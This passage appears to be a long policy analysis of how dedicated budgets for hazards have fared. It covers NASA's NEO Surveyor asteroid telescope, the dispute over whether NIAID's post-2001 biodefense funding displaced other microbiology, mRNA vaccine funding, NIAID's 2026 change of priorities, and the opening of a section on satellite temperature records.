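NASA declined to build NEOCam in 2019, months after the National Academies had recommended a telescope of this kind. A spokesperson told Quartz that the planetary defence programme did not have enough money for the telescope, which would have cost $500 million to $600 million. The agency put ground telescopes and the DART mission first. Scientists described a game of "cosmic chicken", in which NASA's managers were reluctant to favour planetary defence over science while Congress had not set aside money for an asteroid survey. NASA had not asked Congress for the extra $40 million a year that Richard Binzel, an asteroid scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said would allow it to develop and eventually launch the telescope.

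Exempting hazard missions from the science contest would not have been enough, because the planetary defence programme was too small to pay for the telescope. That had changed by fiscal year 2022, when Congress appropriated $143 million for the mission under its new name, NEO Surveyor. Planetary scientists' 2022 decadal survey recommended NEO Surveyor as the top priority for planetary defence, a subject their previous survey had left out. At the end of 2022, NASA formally committed to a launch by June 2028 and a cost of $1.2 billion.

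The price was at least twice the 2019 estimate. Part of the gap may be a difference in coverage, because NASA's formal baselines generally include early design work and operations as well as construction. But NASA also raised the total cost by spreading the work over more years to save money in the short run. SpaceNews reports that in June 2022 the agency took back $33 million of that year's money for other projects. For 2023 it requested only $39.9 million, far less than it had projected, and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. Congress provided at least $90 million, which was too little to restore the original date. Lori Glaze, then head of NASA's planetary science division, took responsibility for the higher cost and attributed it to the delays and budget pressures that the agency had imposed.

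This episode is the best evidence that a dedicated mission can still lose its funding. NEO Surveyor had its own design, purpose and supervising office, but that office is part of NASA's science directorate, and the agency could still move the mission's money to other projects. Only a budget that NASA could not redirect would have prevented this.

A mission with a name and a clear purpose attracts defenders. Congress gave NEO Surveyor more than twice what NASA had requested for 2023. In May 2025, when the White House was proposing to cut NASA's science budget by 47 percent, members of both parties defended planetary defence at a House hearing. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* notes that 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 poll thought planetary defence should be a top priority for NASA, although it received less than 1 percent of the agency's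 budget in 2024. The full budget request for 2026 would have cancelled 19 of NASA's 36 major projects, but Congress kept the agency's funding roughly level. The White House has since proposed cutting that funding by more than 20 percent in 2027.

GAO found that NEO Surveyor was still within its 2022 cost and schedule limits in July 2026 but had little money in reserve. The team had moved $35 million from its 2026 budget into 2025, partly from savings on the rocket, and was worried about its reserves for 2026 and 2027. Detector faults and problems with a new test chamber had also used up spare time in the schedule. In May 2026, the telescope was in integration and testing, with launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). In October, NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready. If the telescope launches in late 2027 and the survey takes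 10 to 12 years, as Mainzer told Congress to expect, NASA will reach the 90 percent goal in the late 2030s, nearly two decades after the deadline.

The $1.2 billion would have covered NEOWISE's estimated running costs for 240 years, but the new telescope may cost less per asteroid. Running NEOWISE's second survey cost an estimated $33,000 for each near-Earth object it measured. Mainzer and colleagues expect NEO Surveyor to discover 200,000 to 300,000, at a cost of $4,000 to $6,000 each. It would match NEOWISE's figure if it found only 36,000. However, most of these asteroids would be much smaller than the ones NEOWISE measured, and finding them all may take longer than the five years in the budget.

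NEO Surveyor will also benefit astronomers who study stars and galaxies. The team plans to combine its exposures into deep images of the sky and publish them every year. NASA refused to fund this kind of work when it was proposed as MaxWISE, but it is part of NEO Surveyor's data system because the team planned it from the start.

### Whether NEOWISE delayed its successor

A borrowed instrument could hold back a better one by using up money or making the need look less urgent. Both telescopes did come to depend on NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which took over NEOWISE in 2016, according to *NEOWISE Reactivation Mission Year Three*, and is now also responsible for NEO Surveyor. But NEOWISE cost only about $5 million a year, so closing it for a decade would have freed about $50 million, at most a tenth of NEOCam's estimated cost. When NASA explained in 2019 what it was funding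 ahead of NEOCam, it did not mention NEOWISE.

It is harder to judge whether NEOWISE made a dedicated mission seem less urgent. Officials may have found it easier to wait while an infrared telescope was already searching, but they would have had little reason to say so. The National Academies warned NASA in 2019 that NEOWISE might have less than a year left and that no existing telescope could meet Congress's goal, so treating NEOWISE as a substitute for a dedicated mission meant ignoring that advice.

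The evidence that NEOWISE helped is firmer. Its successor's designers used about 1,380 near-Earth objects from NEOWISE to estimate how many asteroids are dark and how many are bright. They also based parts of their data system on NEOWISE's, and used its record to support their assumption that the software will correctly link 99 percent of sightings. NEOWISE also strengthened the argument for an infrared telescope, because the abundance of dark asteroids shows how many a visible-light survey is likely to miss. The crucial measurements for that argument came from the months of 2010 when the telescope was still cooled, and had been public for eight years when NASA turned NEOCam down.

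## The case that biodefense money displaced other microbiology

Asteroid researchers waited more than a decade for a large budget of their own, but American biodefense researchers got one within about a year and a half of the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected 22 people and killed five. Most of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIAID also funds research on AIDS, malaria, tuberculosis and the basic biology of microbes. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists protested that work on a few feared germs was crowding out the rest of their field.

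Displacement can mean that NIAID moved money out of other research, that scientists left other research, or that other research would have grown faster without biodefense. NIAID took a fairly small sum from other research in 2003, and many scientists took up biodefense. The budget figures can't show how Congress would otherwise have spent the money, but they allow a rough estimate of how much microbiologists could have lost.

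### The increase from 2001 to 2005

In January 2002 the Bush administration proposed raising NIH's budget by $3.7 billion, the agency's largest one-year increase ever, according to CIDRAP's *Bush proposes five-fold rise in NIH bioterrorism research for 2003* (2002). About 40 percent of the increase was for bioterrorism research. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, noted in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002) that no NIH institute had ever received a larger increase than the one proposed for NIAID.

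The table's figures come from NIAID's reply to the protest, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). A project grant pays for a specific piece of research for several years, usually at a university.

| Fiscal year | Biodefense budget, $ million | Other NIAID budget, $ million | Biodefense share | Biodefense project grants | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
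| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 2% | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2% | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 8% | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 32% | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 39% | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 39% | 887 (estimate) | 3,280 (estimate) |

The 2003 biodefense figure leaves out $371 million that Congress put in a separate NIH account for buildings. With that money included, nearly all the increase came in a single year.

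Much of the new money was never meant for university scientists' own projects. *Bioterror Buys a Budget Boost* (2002), published by Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for AIDS research, breaks down the $1.47 billion of new spending proposed for 2003. Of this, $430 million would go to high-security laboratories and other security measures, $533 million to drug screening, diagnostics and animal models, $134 million to clinical trials, and $376 million, about a quarter, to basic research. By 2005, project grants made up 29 percent of NIAID's biodefense budget, compared with 61 percent of the rest of its budget. Biodefense had 39 percent of the institute's money but only 23 percent of its project grant money.

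### The microbiologists' letter

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the protest, which *Science* published in March 2005 as *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, the director of NIH (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005). The 758 signatories had received NIH grants in bacteriology and mycology (the study of fungi) or had served on the panels that award them. *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities* (Ross, 2007) reports that they included a majority of the 1,143 scientists whom NIH was funding to study how bacteria and fungi function and cause disease. The signatories knew the field well, but they also had an interest in how much money it received.

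The signatories compared NIAID's grants from fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the prioritized bioweapons agents, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell 27 percent, from 627 to 457. Scientists also study model microbes, such as the gut bacterium *E. coli*, to learn how bacteria in general work. Grants for model microbes unrelated to biodefense fell 41 percent, from 490 to 289.

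Losing research on model microbes could do more harm than you would expect from the number of grants, because discoveries about one bacterium often apply to many others, including those that cause anthrax and plague. Altman and colleagues argued that new methods such as genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA, had brought their field close to major breakthroughs. Without funding, those breakthroughs might not happen, or might happen only in other countries. If so, NIH was weakening biodefense as well as public health.

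They also objected to the priorities themselves. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports that Bonnie Bassler of Princeton University, a signatory, contrasted the five people killed by anthrax in the attacks with the millions killed every year by malaria, cholera and other infections. That objection would hold even if every biodefense dollar were new, because a government can spend an additional $1.5 billion a year on the wrong microbes. But the signatories also called the change a "diversion" of research funds, which implies that other microbiology had lost money it would otherwise have had.

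### NIAID's reply

NIAID answered that the biodefense money was an addition to its budget. It said the administration had decided after the attacks that some agency would get these funds, and that the alternatives to NIH were the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. Either might have made less use of university microbiologists. NIAID's non-biodefense budget grew by 52 percent from 2000 to 2005, slightly more than the 50 percent growth in non-biodefense research funding across NIH.

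The institute also criticized the counts. The signatories had looked at grants from four review panels, but 21 panels reviewed NIAID's bacterial physiology applications in 2000, and 30 did by 2004. Their second period was eight months shorter than their first. They had also searched a database of grant summaries that NIH had not designed for statistics. For instance, more summaries contain the word "plague" than there are grants to study the plague bacterium.

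NIAID then listed increases in its spending on other diseases between 2000 and 2004. Malaria research rose by 40 percent, hepatitis B and C by 88 percent and tuberculosis by 105 percent. Research on *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, rose by 270 percent. The institute added that biodefense money had freed some of its general budget by paying for anthrax and plague studies that general microbiology funds had once supported.

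### How well the figures hold up

The difference in length between the two periods explains only part of the decline. Dividing each count by the length of its period gives 98 grants a year for model microbes before 2001 and about 67 a year afterwards, a fall of 32 percent, compared with 41 percent in the raw counts. For other disease-causing microbes, the fall shrinks from 27 percent to 16 percent. These rates are approximate because NIH does not award grants evenly through the year.

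The objection about the panels is more serious. If NIH sent applications on *E. coli* to one of the nine additional panels, awards from the original four would fall even if NIAID funded just as much of the research. NIAID published a graph showing that the total number of bacterial physiology grants from all panels rose sharply in 2003, the year the biodefense money arrived, but the graph did not separate biodefense grants from the others. A count of non-biodefense awards from all 30 panels would have tested the microbiologists' claim directly, but neither side produced one.

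NIAID's totals cannot fill the gap, because they cover viruses, immunology and AIDS as well as bacteria. They also count every grant still running, whereas the microbiologists counted awards. NIAID had 3,376 non-biodefense project grants in 2004 but approved only 845 applications for such grants that year. Since grants commonly last four or five years, a drop in awards takes years to show fully in the total. The total peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and had fallen by an estimated 198, or 6 percent, by 2005.

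NIAID blamed that fall on rising costs and a flattening budget, and its figures support this. Spending on these grants rose 9 percent over the two years, but the average cost of a grant rose 16 percent, to about $495,000 a year. Keeping all 3,478 grants at that price would have cost another $98 million in 2005, or 6 percent of that year's biodefense budget.

The increases for individual diseases are weaker evidence than they look, because NIAID acknowledged that biodefense funds had paid for part of them. Its list of priority agents had more than 50 organisms, including *Salmonella*, influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis. A new grant for drug-resistant tuberculosis could therefore count both as biodefense spending and as proof that biodefense had not harmed tuberculosis research. Such grants helped the scientists who received them, but not those studying microbes that weren't on the list.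 Funding for malaria research grew by 40 percent, slightly less than the 46 percent growth in NIAID's non-biodefense budget over the same four years.

Figures from the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored biological weapons research, suggest that biodefense money did displace other microbiology. Its *CRISP-ER* (2005) compares NIAID's new awards in 1999–2001 with those in 2002–2004, adjusted for inflation. Awards fell by 41 percent for malaria, 20 percent for tuberculosis and 58 percent for hepatitis. The group miscalculated its percentage increases, but these decreases match the sums it gives.

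Both sets of figures could be accurate. NIAID counted all its spending outside its own laboratories, including later payments on grants it had awarded in the years of rapid growth. Total spending on a disease can therefore keep rising for a while after new awards begin to fall. NIAID also did not say that it had adjusted for inflation. It started from 2000, so the large budget increase of 2001 counted as a gain, whereas the Sunshine Project included 2001 in its earlier period. However, the Sunshine Project used the same database of summaries as the microbiologists, so it may have assigned some grants to the wrong disease.

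### The anthrax vaccine and the transfer of money

NIAID certainly took money from other research once, to pay for a new anthrax vaccine. The White House wanted 25 million doses, and Fauci had arranged for an extra $250 million to buy them. Congress refused to let NIH buy medicines in bulk and withdrew the money, but the institute still had to supply the vaccine. Fauci called this an "unfunded mandate" in an interview for *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003). NASA was in a similar position when Congress ordered it to survey asteroids without giving it enough money.

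The White House budget office told NIAID to find the sum, later recalculated as $233 million, within its own budget over two years. Fauci said that biodefense would pay half of the 2003 share and all of the 2004 share, although scientists reacted as though all the money would come from other diseases. If the two shares were equal, other research lost about $58 million. Infection Control Today's *Infectious Diseases and HIV Physicians Oppose Shifting NIAID Research Dollars* (2003) puts the 2003 share at $145 million, with a quarter from AIDS research and another quarter from other non-biodefense work. By that figure, the loss was about $73 million, or 3 percent of NIAID's non-biodefense budget for the year.

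NIAID raised the money by cutting six months from grants awarded in 2003. The cut also affected biodefense researchers. Alex Strongin, who led a team working on drugs against anthrax toxin, asked for five years of funding. The review panel gave him four, and NIAID then took off six months.

A one-year loss of 3 percent cannot explain a one-third fall in grants for model microbes. Even if NIAID's published budget still includes the $73 million as non-biodefense money, the rest of that budget grew by 10 percent in 2003. But NIAID wrote in its 2005 reply that the new biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other important research, and it did not mention the vaccine. That statement is defensible only because the vaccine money was not part of the new funds. The biodefense programme had given the institute a duty that cost more than Congress would pay, and part of the difference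 came from money for AIDS research.

AIDS researchers also doubted that this was an isolated case. Doug Richman, director of an AIDS research centre in San Diego, told Birmingham that he had temporarily closed it in 2002 because NIAID had changed the timing of its grants in a similar way. He said he could not tell from the institute's explanations how much biodefense was costing other programmes.

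### Whether researchers moved into biodefense

In a 2003 progress report, NIAID listed attracting new disciplines to bioterrorism research as one of its goals and described 69 grants it had awarded in 2002 partly for that purpose. About one in 40 of its project grants was for biodefense in 2000. The success rates it published for 2004 imply that about one in four applications that year was for biodefense.

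The Sunshine Project tried to count how many grant recipients were new to the field. Its results appeared in a 2005 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, which Daily Kos quoted. Of the lead scientists who received NIAID grants between 2001 and 2005 to study anthrax, plague or four other priority diseases, 97 percent were new to such research. The number with funding for anthrax rose from 6 to 219.

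Those figures show how fast the field grew, but not where the newcomers had come from. Even if all six original anthrax researchers had stayed, 97 percent of the 219 would have been new. Some newcomers may have been starting their careers, and others may have added an anthrax project to a laboratory that continued its earlier work. Measuring any loss to other fields would require knowing what each scientist had studied before and whether they had stopped.

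There is some evidence that microbiologists felt pressure to switch to biodefense. In 2005 Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* described Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist in Wisconsin who studied how bacteria sense oxygen and was considering a move to biodefense as money in her field grew scarce. Carol Gross, a signatory who studied *E. coli*, said in a report by her university, UCSF (2005), that she had kept her grants but many excellent colleagues had not, and that it was very hard for young people to enter the field.

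Yet in 2004 NIAID funded biodefense applications at only a slightly higher rate than others, 25.9 percent compared with 23.5 percent. The similar rates may mean that researchers had moved into biodefense, since a new pool of money draws applicants until it is nearly as hard to win as the old one. Rates for earlier years would help to show whether this happened, but NIAID did not publish them.

NIAID saw no harm in such moves. It noted that influenza researchers had helped with SARS, then a new disease, in 2003 without weakening influenza research, and that biodefense scientists were still adding to general knowledge of infection. But the SARS emergency was brief, and a biodefense grant could occupy a laboratory for years. The new money also did not always go to the most experienced people. NIAID rejected an application from Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of only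 two researchers in the United States known to have worked on a genuine smallpox protein before September 2001.

### Whether other research would have grown faster

NIAID's best evidence that biodefense did no harm is that its other programmes grew as fast as the rest of NIH. This rules out the possibility that NIAID's other programmes, taken together, paid for biodefense while other institutes did not. But the growth rates could still have matched if biodefense spending had slowed growth throughout NIH.

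One reason to suspect displacement is that the government counted biodefense money towards a promise it had already made to medical research in general. In 1997, long before anyone planned a large biodefense programme, both parties in Congress agreed to double NIH's budget by 2003. Agres reports in *Bioterrorism Projects Boost US Research Budget* that the increase proposed for 2003 would complete the doubling and that about $1.5 billion of it was for bioterrorism. NIH's budget for everything else grew by 9.7 percent in 2003, compared with 15.1 percent in 2001 and 11.4 percent in 2002.

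Suppose the anthrax letters had never been sent and Congress had kept its promise, giving the same $1.5 billion to ordinary research. NIAID's non-biodefense programmes received about a tenth of NIH's non-biodefense money, so they would have received about $150 million more a year, an increase of 6 percent over 2003. Most of the loss from funding biodefense instead would have fallen on cancer, heart disease and the other subjects that NIH funds. At NIAID's usual proportions, about $90 million of the $150 million would have gone to project grants, close to the $98 million needed to prevent the fall in the number of those grants by 2005.

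The microbiologists could therefore have lost grants because of biodefense even if NIAID had moved no money between programmes. But the calculation depends on Congress keeping its promise. Treatment Action Group noted in early 2002 that many people had doubted whether the new administration would complete the doubling. Fauci maintained that the money was for biodefense whichever agency received it. If he was right, the microbiologists would have gained nothing by refusing it and would have lost whatever benefit they drew from the biodefense programme. His account is plausible because the money followed the attacks so quickly, but he was also defending his own institute's budget.

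Once the doubling of NIH's budget ended, money for microbiology would have been tighter even without biodefense spending. *Funding 2004* (Agres) reports that the administration requested an increase of only about 2 percent in NIH's 2004 budget. In March 2005 another 77 scientists, who worked in NIH's own laboratories, complained that its priorities neglected basic science. Unlike the 758, they avoided blaming biodefense, according to *NIH scientists criticize agency* (Miller).

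### What the microbiologists asked NIH to do

Altman and colleagues wanted new programmes for basic microbial science, and they wanted NIH to broaden its definition of biodefense to include such work. The broader definition would have let basic microbiology piggyback on the hazard budget. They did not ask NIH to cut biodefense research or to keep its budget separate. They objected less to sharing a budget than to the use of a list of agents to decide who could share it.

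They also asked NIH to have the same panels judge biodefense and basic research, so that both would meet the same standard. NIAID replied that this already happened when scientists proposed their own projects. But when the institute invited applications on a biodefense topic, it used special panels and set money aside. Scientists working on other subjects could not compete for that money, however good their proposals.

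Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers, and more than 50 members of the American Society for Microbiology later attended a meeting at NIH to describe the opportunities they thought the agency was missing. The society and NIH also held a workshop on basic bacterial research. According to the society's *Basic Research on Bacteria*, the workshop addressed a concern that too few people were training in the field. In 2007 Ebright told Ross that NIH did not appear to have substantively changed its policy or funding.

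## Whether general immunology research prepares for an attack or a pandemic

The microbiologists who protested in 2005 wanted NIH to count basic research on bacteria as biodefense. NIAID was already using biodefense money to fund some basic immunology, the study of how the body detects and fights infection. That money bought protection only to the extent that such research prepares a country for an attack or a pandemic.

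The best evidence that general immunology research helps prepare for an attack or a pandemic comes from the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which drew on decades of general research. But those vaccines also needed money from agencies that prepare for emergencies. In 2026, NIAID dropped biodefense from its aims but kept immunology.

### Preparing for an unknown pathogen

An anthrax vaccine does nothing against a new influenza virus, and nobody knows which microbe will cause the next emergency. An attacker could also alter a familiar one. *Immunology research*, a 2007 commentary by Hackett, Rotrosen, Fauci and a fourth NIAID official, warned that someone might engineer a germ to lack the parts the immune system mainly recognises. A vaccine aimed at those parts would then fail.

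Knowledge of the immune system itself is harder to make obsolete. The body's first defences rely mainly on ten proteins called Toll-like receptors and a few other sensors, which together detect a huge range of microbes. Several of these sensors detect viral RNA. Researchers who know what triggers the sensors can look for better adjuvants, the ingredients that strengthen the body's response to a vaccine, and may be able to use the same adjuvant in vaccines against several diseases.

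An adaptable vaccine method applies the same idea to manufacturing. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for one of the pathogen's proteins. The patient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target a different pathogen, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the rest. *Strengthening the US Medical Countermeasure Enterprise for Biological Threats*, a 2017 policy paper, cites a proposal by the president's science advisers that the country should be able to license a vaccine within six months of deciding to pursue one. Meeting that deadline would be very hard without a method that already worked.

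General research does not stockpile doses, however, and some of the listed agents are proven weapons. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the US health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, assigns about 65 percent of an estimated five-year need of $66.9 billion to emerging diseases and to tools that work against several threats. It adds that the government must still prepare for known threats.

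### Immunology on the biodefense budget

By 2007 NIAID's budget was split roughly equally among AIDS, biodefense, and all other immunology and infectious disease. Most immunology money had traditionally come from the last part, but AIDS and biodefense funds also contributed. The institute's total spending on immunology rose from $406 million in 1999 to $944 million in 2005, but its whole budget grew faster, so immunology's share fell from about 25 percent to 21 percent.

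Hackett and colleagues describe research on how cells detect viral RNA and how to protect the linings of the lungs and gut, where many infections start. They also describe research on how antibody-producing cells mature, and why the immune system attacks transplanted organs or the body's own tissues. The work on viral RNA is clearly relevant to an unknown pathogen, and the work on transplants much less so. Hackett and colleagues do not break down biodefense funding by field, so their figures cannot show whether most of it went to the relevant ones.

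Biodefense money gave NIAID more control over which questions immunologists studied. Research on topics the institute had chosen rose from about 20 percent of its immunology spending to about 30 percent, mainly because of biodefense contracts. That implies an increase from roughly $80 million to $280 million, over a third of the total growth in immunology spending. But about 70 percent of immunology spending still went to projects that scientists had proposed themselves.

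### What counts as biodefense spending

Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, tried to separate biodefense spending from other spending in the same budgets. They examined the civilian programmes in the president's budget request for fiscal year 2014 and included any with a significant biodefense goal, even a secondary one. They left out general disaster programmes that did not mention biodefense, money only for pandemic influenza, and military programmes with no civilian use.

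A programme counted as solely biodefense if it dealt entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians, as BioWatch does by trying to give early warning of a biological attack. A programme with other goals was counted in a second group if it had at least one major element specifically about biodefense. This group included grants to prepare hospitals for disasters and NIAID's entire biodefense research budget of $1.33 billion, because part of that budget paid for basic immunology and other studies relevant to many diseases.

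Of the $6.69 billion total, $5.86 billion (88 percent) was for programmes that also had other goals, and $835 million (12 percent) was for biodefense alone. These figures in the table show how much the total depends on the definition of biodefense spending.

| What counts as biodefense | Fiscal 2014 total, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Programmes solely for biodefense | 0.84 |
| Those programmes plus NIAID's biodefense research | 2.16 |
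| Those programmes plus half the cost of every shared programme | 3.76 |
| The full cost of every programme | 6.69 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, and neither is a good estimate. The lowest leaves out all of NIAID's research, including its work on anthrax and plague. The highest includes the full amount of a hospital grant that would be just as useful after an earthquake. The half share is arbitrary, as any fraction would be unless somebody examined the programmes one by one.

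The percentages are also a poor measure of research. The share going to biodefense-only programmes fell from 34 percent of the total in 2009 to 9 percent in 2013, mostly because the government put $2.2 billion into a fund for buying drugs and vaccines in 2009. The largest cause of the overall increase in 2014 was a proposed laboratory for animal diseases. The analysis also leaves out money that is only for pandemic influenza, so its total is a poor guide to preparation for a pandemic.

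### Who paid for mRNA vaccines before 2020

Another way to judge general research is to start from a useful result and trace the money back. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) used 121 patents and published histories of the vaccines to identify 205 scientists, then found 2,676 NIH grants linked to those scientists' papers. They compared each grant with four essential inventions: the fatty particles that carry the mRNA, the chemical changes that make it usable, the shape of the virus's spike protein, and the technology for turning mRNA into a human vaccine. Only 34 grants were directly related. They added contracts from the Department of Defense and from BARDA, the part of ASPR that develops drugs and vaccines for health emergencies.

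| Source | Spending before 2020, $ million in 2022 prices | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 148 | Moderna's mRNA vaccine against Zika |
| Department of Defense | 72 | Vaccine development at Moderna and CureVac |
| NIAID | 99 | Basic research and clinical trials |
| Other NIH institutes | 18 | Basic research |

Defence and emergency agencies therefore paid about 65 percent of the $337 million. The share from ordinary medical research budgets is uncertain because Lalani and colleagues do not say which part of NIAID's budget its $99 million came from. That share was 5 percent if all of the $99 million was biodefense money and 35 percent if none of it was.

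The discoveries owed little to lists of feared germs. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found how to alter mRNA so that it did not provoke a violent immune reaction. Knowledge of the spike protein grew out of attempts to understand why a 1966 vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus, had failed. The Defense Department's research agency began investing in mRNA vaccines in 2011, to protect soldiers from infectious disease, and BARDA followed in 2016. These agencies, which had a hazard to prepare for, paid companies to turn ideas from general research into vaccines.

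Those companies also had to try their general method on particular diseases. CureVac tested it against rabies in 2013, and defence money supported work on Zika, chikungunya and HIV. So a project on a single pathogen can help prepare for others, as Hackett and colleagues predicted in 2007.

The 65 percent depends heavily on which grants the researchers counted. They left out another 603 NIH grants, worth $5.9 billion, which they classed as indirectly related without reading the abstracts. If a tenth of that money belonged in the total for the years before 2020, NIH would have paid about three quarters of that total. The study also leaves out spending by private companies and other countries, including the Canadian government's funding for the fatty particles.

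Tracing money back from a success cannot show how often general research succeeds. Sell and Watson put NIAID's biodefense research budget at $17.2 billion from 2001 to 2014, counting the amount requested for 2014. Even if the whole $99 million had come from that budget, it would be less than 1 percent. The rest may have been just as valuable or almost useless. To find out, somebody would have to follow a random sample of grants forward from, say, 2005, including the failures. Failures are also hard to judge. Lalani and colleagues cite research suggesting that $15 billion of work on HIV vaccines, after repeated setbacks, laid the groundwork for Covid-19 vaccines.

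### NIAID changes its aims in 2026

In January 2026, *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya, 2026) announced that NIAID would replace its three priorities with two: the infectious diseases that most affect Americans now, and immunology, including allergic and autoimmune disease. Jeffery Taubenberger was then the institute's acting director, John Powers his senior adviser and Jay Bhattacharya the director of NIH. They wrote that much of the public had lost trust in the institute during the pandemic, that its work had neither prevented Covid-19 nor spared Americans one of the developed world's highest rates of excess deaths, and that allergies and autoimmune diseases had become more common. They also argued that, since nobody can accurately predict the next pandemic, the best preparation is to treat common infections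 better.

Staff then received emailed instructions to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages. Nature obtained the emails, and Scientific American published Nature's article as *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. At the time, about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget funded work on biodefense and emerging diseases. Some patient groups welcomed the new aims. In *NIAID's new research vision reflects an important shift*, Golant (2026) wrote for the Food Allergy Fund that immune health was at last getting the recognition it deserved.

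Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the approach "full of hubris". She told Nature that scientists do know which groups of viruses are more likely to cause epidemics, so it makes sense to study them in advance. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's centre on emerging infectious diseases, said that NIAID's anticipatory research had helped produce Covid-19 vaccines in record time. She objected to treating present health and future threats as alternatives, because people with chronic conditions are at greater risk in a pandemic.

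The critics have the stronger argument. Pandemic deaths depend on much besides research, and Taubenberger and colleagues themselves say that NIAID's role is not to set policy. A fairer test is whether NIAID's research reduced the harm. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. The officials are right that prediction is unreliable, but that is also the main argument for adaptable vaccines and does not by itself favour research on common infections.

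HealthDay (2026) reported in May that Taubenberger had since stepped down for unknown reasons. NIH had also moved two senior grants officials to another institute and offered the head of the allergy and immunology division a different post, even though the new aims favour that field. Bhattacharya attributed these moves to the change of focus, which he said still included Ebola and hantavirus. In November, NIH's *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026) announced Powers's permanent appointment. He will carry out a new strategic plan with a budget of $6.56 billion, almost the same as before. NIH still describes responding to emerging threats as part of the institute's role.

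The effect on grants is harder to measure. According to Senator Patty Murray's *Senator Murray Presses NIH Director on Trump's Proposal*, the administration had ended more than 1,000 infectious disease grants and $500 million in mRNA vaccine contracts by May. NIAID had also stopped funding a group that studied the type of hantavirus then causing a deadly outbreak. Murray, a Democrat, was attacking the administration's whole record since January 2025, so her totals do not separate the effect of the new aims from that of other decisions. ASPR's July plan shows NIH's spending on countermeasures rising from $2.85 billion in 2025 to $3.50 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is only a budget request, but it suggests that the government's accounts can change independently of the label on NIAID's web pages.

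### Which hazard work is lost

Much of the general research would continue without a biodefense budget. The new aims include research on the immune system, drug-resistant infections and better influenza vaccines, all of which could help in a pandemic. The mRNA method also has commercial prospects, and companies are testing it against influenza and cancer.

Smallpox is a much harder case, because nobody has the disease. An institute that ranks diseases by their current burden has no reason to study it, just as a panel that ranked telescopes by scientific return had little reason to complete a search for dangerous asteroids. Anthrax and plague cause so few American cases that they would also rank near the bottom until an attack. NIAID's biodefense money also supports monitoring dangerous pathogens as they spread and developing treatments for radiation and chemical exposure. That work is at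 risk too, and better allergy research would not replace any of it.

Some of this work needs special facilities and a government buyer. In March, Senator Van Hollen (2026) and colleagues asked about the future of NIAID's research facility at Fort Detrick, where a safety stand-down had begun the year before. NIH normally takes a promising drug or vaccine through early development, and then BARDA takes over. ASPR warns that products without a commercial market may disappear if the national stockpile cannot afford them. If NIAID also stops the early research, the stockpile will have fewer such products to buy.

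Another agency could take over the work, but Gronvall noted that few have the budget or laboratories for basic research on these threats. The White House office for pandemic preparedness has been idle since June 2025, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

The Defense Department is the most likely successor, and it may use NIAID's money. In September, Nature's *Revealed* (2026) disclosed an agreement that could move projects worth hundreds of millions of dollars from NIAID to the military. *NIH to use part of its budget* describes a ten-year arrangement in which NIAID would fund the department's advanced development of countermeasures against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and biological, chemical and nuclear threats. A health budget would then fund hazard research that the health institute no longer wanted to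 lead. The military would have more control over that research, and advanced development would not replace the basic studies that come before it.

Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, objected in a statement from the committee's Democrats that Congress already funds the department's own countermeasure programmes. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman, replied in the committee's *Cole Corrects Democrat Falsehoods on Interagency Transfers* (2026) that NIH had not transferred any money as of September 4.

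## Whether weather satellites can measure climate change accurately

Since late 1978, American weather satellites have carried microwave sounders, which measure air temperature at different heights for forecasters. Climate scientists use the same readings to work out how fast the atmosphere is warming. They can check the resulting temperature record against other measurements, so its accuracy is easier to judge than the contribution of immunology spending to biodefense.

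The first version of the satellite record, published in 1990, showed no warming. The record now covers more than 47 years and clearly shows that the lower atmosphere has warmed, but it gives the rate only roughly. For 1981 to 2022, the three main research groups' estimates range from 0.13 to 0.20 °C per decade. Zou (2024), a scientist at the US weather agency NOAA, cites an international requirement that such a record be stable to within 0.02 °C per decade. The spread between the groups' estimates is more than three times that.

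### How oxygen gives the temperature of a layer of air

Oxygen makes up a nearly constant share of the air, and its molecules emit microwaves more strongly the warmer they are. A satellite can therefore measure this emission to find the temperature of the air it came from.

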